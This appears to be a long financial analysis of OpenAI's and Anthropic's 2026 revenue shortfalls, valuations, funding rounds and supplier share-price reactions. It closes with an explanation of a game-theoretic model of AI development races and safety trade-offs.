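The account comes from unnamed people. Friar and Altman denied a rift over compute, but she could still have given the warning. Any finance chief might give the same warning about commitments this large, so it does not show that she expected OpenAI to default.

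OpenAI would probably need to raise more money even if it met its own sales forecasts. It forecast sales of $105 billion for 2027 and $280 billion or more for 2030. If sales grew steadily between those years, they would total about $730 billion over the four years. That is slightly less than its reported $750 billion of compute commitments, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff, partners and other suppliers.

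The same forecasts show what it would cost OpenAI to buy its capacity a year too early. If its revenue grew as planned but one year late, reaching $35 billion in 2027 and $105 billion in 2028, its total revenue for the four years would be about $245 billion lower than forecast, at less than $490 billion. That shortfall is almost twice the money OpenAI had on its balance sheet in September.

If the $600 billion and the $750 billion measure the same thing, OpenAI took on about $150 billion of new commitments in the months after Friar's reported warning. Its sales surged in that period and then stalled. OpenAI may have judged that the surge justified the orders, or that it would lose more by running short, as Anthropic had.

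## How does a forecast become a valuation, and what does a miss do to it?

OpenAI's compute commitments are larger than the revenue it forecasts through 2030, so it will have to keep selling shares. The price of those shares depends on the earnings investors expect, most of which they expect several years from now. A missed quarterly target matters to investors mainly because it changes those expectations.

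### Sales multiples

The quickest way to value a laboratory is to multiply its sales by a number taken from similar companies. Investors usually multiply profits, but a company that loses money has none, so they use sales. In June 2026 the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) calculated in *Anthropic* that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion was 20.5 times its run rate of $47 billion. OpenAI's $852 billion was 26 to 34 times its run rate, depending on the run-rate estimate.

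A price of 20 times sales implies a forecast that sales will become many times larger. If sales never grew and the company turned 20 cents of each dollar of sales into cash for its owners, a buyer at that price would wait 100 years to get the money back.

The multiple also depends on which sales the investor counts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* put Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in late November at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Its run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, so that valuation was less than 19 times the run rate.

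Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that staff may receive later through stock options and restricted stock. Without those shares, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion at the same share price.

### Discounted cash

The other common method adds up the cash a company will produce for its owners, giving less weight to cash that arrives later. If investors want a 12% annual return for the risk they take, a dollar that arrives in four years is worth about 64 cents today.

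Rolfes used that 12% and assumed that Anthropic's cash flow would grow by 3% a year after 2030. Cash that grows by 3% forever, discounted at 12%, is worth the next year's cash divided by 9%. Discounting the result back four years gives:

Value today = cash in 2030 × 1.03 ÷ 0.09 ÷ 1.12⁴ ≈ 7.3 × cash in 2030

To justify a $965 billion valuation, Anthropic would need to produce about $133 billion in cash in 2030. Rolfes gave a range of $120 billion to $135 billion. He assumed that Anthropic would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as cash, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

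The formula leaves out any cash that arrives before 2030, but this makes little difference. Anthropic's free cash flow was $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Four years at that pace would bring in about $27 billion, less than 3% of the valuation.

| Rolfes's scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Cash in 2030 | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
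| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

Revenue is about two and a half times as high in the bull case as in the bear case, but the company's value is about six times as high because it also keeps more of each dollar of revenue.

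Rolfes counted all compute, including training, as a cost of sales, so his gross margins are much lower than those that count only the cost of serving customers. On that basis, Anthropic's margin was about 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. The $1.5 trillion price in November matches his bull case, which requires a margin of at least 55%. Investors who paid it presumably expected either margins to recover or growth to stay high long after 2030, a possibility his formula excludes.

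### What does $1.25 trillion assume?

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose an investor bought some and wanted to earn 25% a year for four years. OpenAI would then have to be worth about $3.05 trillion:

$1.25 trillion × 1.25⁴ ≈ $3.05 trillion

If investors then paid ten times sales, OpenAI would need a run rate of $305 billion. Reaching that would take growth of about 57% a year from the $50 billion it had in November, or about 49% a year from the $62 billion implied by its internal outlook.

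The example assumes that OpenAI issues no new shares and pays no dividends. The multiple of ten is a guess, set well below the 25 times run rate that the investor paid, because growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Run rate needed in four years | Yearly growth from $50 billion | Yearly growth from $62 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
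| As above | $305 billion | 57% | 49% |
| Investors then pay 15 times sales | $203 billion | 42% | 35% |
| Investors then pay 5 times sales | $610 billion | 87% | 77% |
| The investor accepts 15% a year | $219 billion | 45% | 37% |
| OpenAI issues 5% more shares each year | $371 billion | 65% | 56% |

If OpenAI's 2030 revenue matched its $280 billion forecast, the investor in the first row would make about 22% a year. If revenue were half that, the return would be about 3% a year, less than many government bonds pay. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the investor therefore needs OpenAI to roughly meet its forecast.

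A miss can lower the valuation by reducing the revenue it is based on or the growth investors expect. An investor who had expected OpenAI to have $62 billion in revenue and grow 49% a year, and who still expects that growth, would now pay about $1.0 trillion. That is 19% less than before, the same percentage as the miss. If the investor also lowers the growth forecast to 40% a year because of the miss, the price falls to about $790 billion, 37% less than before. An investor who thinks the missing sales are only a few months late would hardly change the price. The same $12 billion shortfall can therefore lower the valuation by almost nothing or by several hundred billion dollars, depending on what investors think caused it.

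### OpenAI's funding round

OpenAI's valuation rose even though the company missed targets early in 2026. It closed a round in March with $122 billion of commitments at a valuation of $852 billion, and The Wall Street Journal reported the misses in April. In September OpenAI was asking investors for $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

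The October dispute over the run rate may have done more harm. Based on the $70 billion figure then in circulation, a $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times sales, about the multiple investors paid for Anthropic in May. Based on the $50 billion that OpenAI confirmed, it was 28 times. UA.News' *Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave shares fall after OpenAI revenue data* relayed CNBC's view that OpenAI was under pressure to justify even its $852 billion valuation.

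Later that month, The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* reported that OpenAI was close to raising $30 billion at a $1.2 trillion valuation. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited an October 30 Financial Times report that put the round at $20 billion and the valuation at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI collected about $11 billion at that valuation on November 6, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*.

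By early December it was struggling to raise the other $9 billion and had given investors more time to decide. It had also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

The fourth-quarter miss became public five weeks after OpenAI cut the round, when the Journal reported it. Investors in the talks could have seen flat October sales before the public did, but there is no report that they did. The wider market alone could explain the lower price. A sell-off in technology shares began in October, and investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by 25% that month, while OpenAI's asking price fell by 11%.

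Market conditions are a poorer explanation for the trouble in filling the round. Investors ordered more than $500 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The comparison favors Anthropic, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to get only part of it, and they can sell listed shares on any trading day. Even so, OpenAI could not find $9 billion in the same weeks.

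Investors who spoke to the Financial Times pointed to the losses. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Forlini suggested that slowing revenue could be another reason.

Some investors also thought that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. Someone who expects a lower price in six months has little reason to buy now, so doubts about the listing could have slowed the private round.

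| | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | about $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1,250 billion | $50 billion | 25 |
| OpenAI, November 2026, with partners' gross sales | $1,250 billion | about $70 billion | 18 |
| Anthropic's listing, November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $81 billion | 19 |

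OpenAI's valuation rose 47% between March and November, but its run rate doubled, so investors were paying about a quarter less for each dollar of sales. With revenue counted the same way at both companies, they paid about as much for a dollar of OpenAI's sales as for a dollar of Anthropic's. Given how much more OpenAI loses than Anthropic, some investors understandably thought its price was still too high.

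### Anthropic's listing

Some investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's valuation before its listing, although no missed target had been reported. In early October investors expected the company to be worth about $2 trillion. On October 14 it told them that its growth had slowed in the third quarter, and some then discussed $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. CNA's sources blamed the slower growth, while HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributed the lower estimates to a fall in AI shares that had already begun. The timing does not show how much each contributed.

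The stock market's effect on Anthropic's valuation is easier to see three weeks later. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4%. The next day investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, down from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion a few days before, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The estimates fell by about 14%, roughly twice as much as the index, with no reported change in Anthropic's business.

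Part of the later fall in Anthropic's reported valuation appears to reflect which shares were counted. On November 10, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) compared the top valuation of $1.02 trillion with the $1.5 trillion that investors had discussed earlier. The $1.02 trillion appears to leave out the staff's future shares. With those shares included, a price of $78 values the company at about $1.4 trillion.

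Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, above the proposed range. The sale raised $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies separately agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price, so some reports put the total above $100 billion. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google's purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward money they had already promised, so only about half of the $26 billion was new.

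| Date | Share price | Fully diluted valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97 | about $1.8 trillion |
| November 24, lowest | $79.42 | about $1.4 trillion |
| December 3 | about $120 | about $2.2 trillion |

The market was falling in the week of the listing, but that explains only part of the drop below the offer price. On November 23 the main American indexes had their best day since April 2025. Anthropic's shares missed that rally and fell as much as 9% the next day. The Straits Times listed several worries, including share sales by insiders and cheaper open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million.

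The banks that ran the sale had also lost a reason to support the price. Underwriters usually sell more shares than the company has issued. If the price drops, they buy the extra shares back on the market, which helps support the price. They can instead buy new shares from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's underwriters did that, which raised the sale to $93.5 billion and left them with no shares to buy back.

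By December 3 the shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Hindustan Times, which put Anthropic above the $2 trillion that investors had expected before the October meeting. The filing gave investors one good reason for confidence. The run rate had grown by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, about the same monthly pace as in the third quarter, so growth had stopped slowing. But between November 19 and December 3, Anthropic's value fell by about $600 billion and then rose by about $700 billion, even though the company published no new quarterly results. Swings that large make it hard to say how much any single forecast was worth.

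### Why did a rising valuation produce a $72.4 billion loss?

The loss came from the convertible notes Anthropic has used to raise some of its money. Suppose a laboratory borrows $10 billion and lets the lenders swap the debt for 500 million shares, or $20 a share. If the shares rise to $50, the notes are worth $25 billion, because the lenders could get that much for the shares. If the laboratory carries the notes at their current value, it has to report the $15 billion increase in its debt as a loss, even though it borrowed only $10 billion.

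Anthropic's non-cash charges of this kind were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026) reported that the estimated value of the notes tripled in 2025.

The loss still reflects a real cost to the other shareholders. In the example, they give up shares worth $25 billion for $10 billion in cash, so each owns a smaller part of the company than if the laboratory had waited and sold shares at $50.

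The rule also works in reverse. If the shares in the example fell from $50 to $40, the notes would be worth $20 billion and the laboratory would report a $5 billion gain. Its net result would improve because its share price had fallen, so the operating result is a better guide to how the business is doing. TechCentral.ie states that OpenAI lost more in one quarter than Anthropic had lost since its founding. This can only refer to operating losses, since the charges on the notes alone add up to $113 billion.

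### What a lower valuation changes

A somewhat lower valuation does little harm by itself. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI has to give new investors 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. It had more than $130 billion at the end of September and expected to burn $40 billion in 2027, so it can also manage for a while without the missing $9 billion.

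The price matters much more if OpenAI needs a large sum after a bad year. If its sales arrived a year late, it would lose $245 billion. Raising that much would take about 16% of the company if investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion before the new money, and about 24% if they valued it at the $790 billion in the example above. Borrowing instead would be expensive because OpenAI has no rating from the large credit agencies.

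Amazon has committed up to $15 billion more to Anthropic, subject to conditions, and Google had committed $20 billion tied to performance targets, of which it provided $10 billion in November. The remaining $25 billion or so would pay for about seven months of Anthropic's compute at the third quarter's rate. If the targets concern revenue, a miss could hold back the money just when Anthropic was short of it.

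The Broadcom loan has a similar effect, because it converts into shares at a discount if Anthropic misses its revenue conditions. Converting the full $42 billion would create about 410 million new shares at a share price of $120 and about 620 million at $80. Other shareholders would lose most if Anthropic missed a condition while its share price was low, and the miss itself could easily push the price down.

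The share price affects staff pay in much the same way. A laboratory that promises an engineer $1 million in shares gives about 8,300 shares at $120 each, or 12,500 at $80. If the price falls after the award, the engineer's pay falls too, and the laboratory may have to offer more shares or cash to keep people. At OpenAI, share pay probably accounts for the $2.6 billion gap between the latest quarterly loss and the adjusted one, and paying that in cash would add about $10 billion a year to its cash burn. OpenAI's staff also have to wait longer to sell their shares on a public market, because the listing has moved to 2027.

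A higher share price can also cost a company more cash. Staff owe tax on the value of their shares when they receive them, and employers often keep some of the shares and pay the tax in cash. Anthropic said it would use part of the money from its listing for such taxes.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have no share price of their own. If one of them missed a sales target, its parent's advertising revenue would still fund it. If investors even heard of the miss, they would treat it as a small part of a much larger company's results.

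The parents can also use that business to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported that in October Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, its largest such sale. That is more than Anthropic raised from the public, and Meta did not have to persuade anyone that its AI models would pay for themselves by 2030.

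They still face this pressure, however. They went to investors because AI spending had become hard to cover from their own cash, and TechCentral.ie noted that doubts about the returns on that spending had hurt both companies. Their shareholders can object to the spending, but judge it against the profits of the whole company.

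## What do laboratories and their suppliers do after a shortfall?

Google can pay for a weak year in AI out of its advertising sales, but OpenAI has to earn more, spend less or find new investors. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $12 billion below its internal outlook, or about $1 billion a month. The table compares that gap with the steps OpenAI could take. The amounts are rough, and some are based on its 2025 costs.

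| Step | Time before it helps | Yearly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charge subscribers more | Weeks | $12 billion, if 100 million paying users each paid $10 more a month and none cancelled |
| Sell more advertising | Months | $3 billion in total, at the rate of its best day so far |
| Stop serving free users | Weeks | About $4 billion in inference costs |
| Cut staff | Months | At most about $1.5 billion, the whole company's cash pay in 2025 |
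| Delay computing contracts | Months or longer, and the supplier has to agree | About $60 billion for the Oracle contract alone |
| Sell shares | Weeks to months | $20 billion, once |

A price rise would close the gap fastest on paper, but OpenAI and its rivals have been cutting prices, and its customers can leave.

### Earning more

OpenAI's newest large source of revenue is advertising in ChatGPT. At an Axios conference, Friar said ad revenue had reached an annualized $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping after Thanksgiving, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier. According to Gupta, she added that this was a single day, that she did not want to "oversell it" and that the rate would take a while to steady.

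Her caution was justified. A yearly rate of $3 billion is $8.2 million a day and a rate of $2 billion is $5.5 million a day, so the extra $1 billion in the yearly rate came from $2.7 million of additional sales on one of the best days of the year for advertisers.

Advertising may even have missed its own forecast. OpenAI projected $2 per free user for 2026, or about $2 billion from roughly a billion free users. Its advertising first reached a pace of $2 billion a year in November, so the total for 2026 must be well below that, though the projection may have included other income from free users, such as commissions on purchases.

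OpenAI also pointed to its cybersecurity products, which Forlini describes as another major focus. It sells them under a program called Daybreak but gave no sales figure. OpenAI mentioned advertising and cybersecurity in answer to the Journal's December report, but it had started both businesses before the fourth quarter, so neither was a response to that quarter's miss. The $62 billion outlook presumably already included some advertising growth, in which case advertising narrows the gap only if it exceeds the plan.

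OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, was not a response either. The company appointed her in December 2025, before any of the misses became public.

### Spending less

OpenAI could restrict free use within days, but if its computing contracts are take-or-pay, it would owe the same amount even if it used less computing. It would then gain only if paying customers or researchers could use the freed chips. Restricting free use would also shrink the audience for its advertising.

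Staff cuts or a complete hiring freeze would save OpenAI little cash, because it pays its employees mostly in shares.

Delaying contracts would save far more, but OpenAI's reported commitments have grown by about $150 billion since April.

On April 27, 2026, the day the Journal reported the missed targets, OpenAI and Microsoft announced changes to an important contract between them. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud company, and its total revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped. The companies must have been negotiating for some time, so the article cannot have prompted the changes, although weak sales early in the year might have. Wider distribution could bring in new customers, but the cap will save OpenAI money only once its payments reach the limit.

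The effort to control costs that the Journal described in April is the closest thing to a reported response to a miss. OpenAI decided to shrink its funding round weeks before the December miss became public.

### Why do suppliers' shares fall?

A supplier's backlog is the value of the contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, and investors treat it as a guide to future sales. Much of the backlog at several cloud companies comes from OpenAI. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), from the German investor site Aktiencheck, lists OpenAI's commitment to each supplier as a share of that supplier's latest reported backlog.

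| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Largest possible share of the supplier's backlog | Share price on December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 45% | -9.4% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% | -3.7% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% | -1.7% |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | 17% | -12.2% |
| Cerebras | More than $20 billion | Not given | -17.7% |

Many of the commitments are upper limits, and suppliers do not disclose how much of their backlog comes from OpenAI, so the true shares are probably lower.

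Oracle's contract with OpenAI starts in 2027 and averages $60 billion a year for about five years, which is more than OpenAI's run rate in November. Oracle will be paid in full only if OpenAI's sales grow a great deal or investors keep making up the difference, so a report of flat sales makes full payment less likely.

The size of the contract does not explain the size of the fall, however. Microsoft's possible exposure is twice CoreWeave's as a share of backlog, yet Microsoft's shares fell less than a third as much. Debt probably explains much of the difference. If a company has $100 billion in assets and owes $70 billion, shareholders are left with $30 billion. If the assets lose 5% of their value, shareholders lose $5 billion, or 17% of their stake. Without the debt, they would lose 5%.

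CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, owed about $47 billion at the end of September. Oracle owed about $167 billion, including leases, and its credit rating was one step above junk. Cerebras, a chip designer that listed its shares in May, depends on OpenAI most directly, because its contract with OpenAI is worth almost 40 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million.

### From investment to compute purchases and back

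Some suppliers also own part of the laboratories that buy from them. The money can then go round in a loop:

1. A supplier invests in a laboratory.
2. The laboratory uses the money to pay for computing capacity.
3. The supplier reports the payments as sales and the rest of the contract as backlog.
4. The larger backlog lifts the supplier's share price and makes banks more willing to lend to it.
5. The supplier builds more data centers and can afford to invest in the laboratory again.

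Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on the cloud company's chips. Providing the service costs the cloud company $6 billion. It reports $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of gross profit, but it now has $6 billion less cash and a stake in the laboratory. If the stake keeps its $10 billion value, the company has gained $4 billion. If the stake falls to $3 billion, the company has lost $3 billion, and the laboratory will probably also order less next year.

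Microsoft is the largest example. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and earned $10 billion of revenue from it in the September quarter, about 11% of its own sales, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), also from Aktiencheck. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10.0 billion, so Microsoft's charges about equaled OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI still owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, roughly $2 billion of those charges was revenue share and the rest was mostly compute. OpenAI had to cover most of its other costs with investors' money.

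Customers use much of the computing power that laboratories buy from suppliers that have invested in them, so the sales are real. But a shortfall at a laboratory can reduce both the supplier's orders and the value of its investment at the same time.

OpenAI has lent $1 billion to Cerebras, which supplies it with chips. It also holds warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares at a set price. If OpenAI ordered fewer chips, it would reduce the value of those warrants.

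SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is borrowing money to invest in OpenAI. In September it obtained an $11.87 billion loan for this purpose, more than the $10 billion it had sought, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. Its financing costs in the September quarter were 462 billion yen, or about $2.9 billion.

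SoftBank has not changed the value of its OpenAI shares in its accounts since March, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*. A funding round at $1.25 trillion would still give SoftBank a gain of about $50 billion. A round below $852 billion would cause a loss of about $11 billion for each 10% fall in the valuation, and SoftBank's debts would stay the same.

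### Share prices on three days

News reports of these sell-offs mix closing prices with prices from earlier in the day. On December 4, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* reported CoreWeave down 11.7%, and Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* reported it down 14%. The stock closed down 12.2%.

The table uses closing prices where news reports gave them. Figures in brackets come from trading during the day and may differ from the close.

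| | April 28 (missed targets) | October 8 (run rate of $50 billion) | December 4 (fourth-quarter miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | (-7%) | -8% | -12.2% |
| Oracle | (-5%) | -5.5% | -9.4% |
| SoftBank, in Tokyo | Almost -10% | (-6.1%, on October 9) | -7% |
| Nvidia | -1.6% | -2.9% | -7.8% |
| AMD | No figure | -3.9% | -8.0% |
| Broadcom | No figure | -4% | -7.8% |
| Anthropic | Not yet listed | Not yet listed | +4.1% |
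| Nasdaq Composite | -0.9% | -1.3% | -2.4% |
| S&P 500 | -0.5% | -0.5% | -1.5% |

The April figures come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), CNA's *Oracle, CoreWeave shares drop after report flags OpenAI growth worries* and Roytburg's *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (2026). The October figures come from Wheatley, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks* and 每日经济新闻's *软银集团股价跌幅扩大至6.1%* (2026). Most of the December closes are in Aktiencheck's *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026).

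There was other news besides OpenAI's on each of these days. In April, chip shares had just ended an 18-session run of gains, and investors were taking profits. Oil rose 3.7% to almost $100 a barrel, and a Federal Reserve decision and results from four of the largest technology companies were due the next day.

In October, oil rose 3.6% after reports that the United States was considering a large attack on Iran. Treasury yields were near their highest in years, which worried investors, but yields fell that day. Falling yields usually help shares by making future profits worth more today, so they do not explain the drop in share prices.

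The December market drop is the hardest to interpret because there was other bad news. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced senators on December 3 over the company's chips reaching China, and Nvidia's quarterly report was late. The United States had also lost 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Investors moved into government bonds, and the ten-year yield fell from 5.09% to 5.01%, The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* reported. Investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

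The timing helps separate the effect of the OpenAI report from that of the hearing and the jobs figures. The Journal published the report late on Thursday, New York time, after the hearing but before Friday's jobs figures. SoftBank's shares, trading in Tokyo at the time, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss. By about 2:30 a.m. in New York, Oracle was down 4.7% and CoreWeave 7.1% in overnight trading. Those declines were half of Oracle's final loss and almost 60% of CoreWeave's. Few people trade at that hour, so the prices are only a rough guide.

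Investors then distinguished more carefully between companies. Meta, which depends little on OpenAI, was down 1.7% overnight but only 0.3% at the close. Alphabet and Amazon also recovered a little, while Microsoft's decline more than doubled.

### Did the markets over-react?

In April, Gene Munster, a technology analyst and managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, told Roytburg that the Journal's article was true but "an example of over-analyzing", because OpenAI's revenue was probably still doubling every year. He also noted that the article didn't make clear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious targets. His firm owns OpenAI shares, so he had an interest in playing down the news.

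He was right about sales, since OpenAI now expects its 2026 revenue to be about 2.7 times that of 2025.

Munster was also reassured that OpenAI's compute contracts depend on its growth. If that means OpenAI can buy less compute when it grows more slowly, Oracle would bear more of the shortfall, which would benefit OpenAI's shareholders at the expense of Oracle's.

Suppliers' shares have fallen further since April, which does not support the view that April's fall was excessive. Oracle traded at $159.80 and CoreWeave at $104 early on April 28, after the report had pushed them down. They closed at $97.52 and $47.94 on December 4, down 39% and 54%. But the falls of October 8 and December 4 together account for under a third of those declines, so most of the losses came on days without a major report about OpenAI's revenue.

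Luke Lango, editor of the newsletter Innovation Investor, took the opposite view. In December he told Kiplinger that OpenAI's flat revenue was "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started" because it challenged the assumption that demand for AI grows exponentially. Ellen Wang, a JPMorgan analyst, called the shortfall a shock to the market.

Lango still thought customers were probably moving to other suppliers, not using less AI, since Anthropic's sales were growing well. Anthropic's record share price that day fits his explanation, but Broadcom's 7.8% fall fits it less well. Broadcom will supply Anthropic with $161 billion of leased equipment, so its shares should not have fallen that much if customers were simply moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Some investors apparently feared that laboratories in general would spend less, or doubted that Anthropic could pay for everything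 it had ordered.

### What Oracle did

Oracle has responded to doubts about OpenAI mainly by raising money early. At the start of November it raised $20 billion, half from new shares and half from bonds paying up to 8.65% interest, according to Aktiencheck's *Oracle Aktie bricht im Nachthandel ein* (2026). On November 20 it announced that it had secured all the funding for the OpenAI contract, and its shares rose more than 12%.

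The announcement addressed Oracle's ability to fund the data centers, but not OpenAI's ability to pay for using them. The cost of insuring Oracle's bonds against default had reached a record before the December report. Oracle's shares closed below $100 on December 4, which would make another share sale more expensive for existing shareholders.

Oracle may be able to find another customer for some of the capacity built for OpenAI. Anthropic, already an Oracle customer and short of compute, could take it over if the sites and chips are suitable. But Anthropic has large commitments of its own and would have little reason to pay the price OpenAI agreed to.

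## Does pressure for revenue change when models are released?

A laboratory that needs more revenue also has a reason to release its next model sooner, because sales jump when customers like a new model. Evidence that laboratories release models early for this reason is harder to find. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for safety or security reasons, and OpenAI did so while it was trying to raise money.

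### What does a week's delay cost?

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, four weeks before the end of a quarter in which the company's run rate rose from about $28 billion to about $50 billion. The model therefore cannot account for the whole $22 billion increase.

OpenAI's booked revenue helps show when the growth happened. If the run rate had stayed at $28 billion through August and risen only in September, OpenAI would have booked about $7.9 billion in the quarter, but it booked $10.0 billion. Assuming the run rate rose steadily through August and again in September, it must have been near $45 billion at the end of August to produce that total, leaving a gain of about $5 billion in September. If $0.4 billion of the booked revenue came from sources the run rate excludes, such as advertising, September's gain would be about $8.5 billion.

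A one-week delay would have postponed the rise in sales by a week, costing OpenAI roughly $100 million to $160 million in revenue on these figures. Its adjusted operating loss was about $840 million a week, so the delay would have increased one week's loss by 12% to 19%, before any savings on inference.

This estimate could easily be wrong by half or more in either direction. OpenAI also gained in September from price cuts and customers' dissatisfaction with Anthropic's models, and it would have kept some of those sales without GPT-6. But a rival could release a strong model during the lost week and win customers who would otherwise have signed up with OpenAI.

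Delaying a release could lower a laboratory's valuation by much more than the lost sales. In November, investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times its run rate. If GPT-6 had come out a week later, the run rate at the end of September would have been missing perhaps a quarter of that month's gain, which at the same multiple is worth $30 billion to $50 billion. Investors who knew the reason would not cut the price by that much. Still, a laboratory has most to gain from a quick release just before it measures its run rate for a funding round.

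### A model of a race

Rivals make the pressure worse, because each laboratory's caution gives the others an opening. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. They wrote about a race to build the first very powerful AI, not about product launches, and the model works like this:

1. Several teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
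2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*. The authors call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

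Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*) on average. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

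The leader does best by being as careful as it can without tempting the second team to try to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or full safety if this exceeds 1. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, even if it would prefer to take more. The table gives the resulting chance of a disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
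| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, the race is also more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, *µ* / (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%, and it rises to 67% if the teams know all the capabilities. With five teams and the same values of *µ* and *e*, the chance is 80% even when no team knows any capability.

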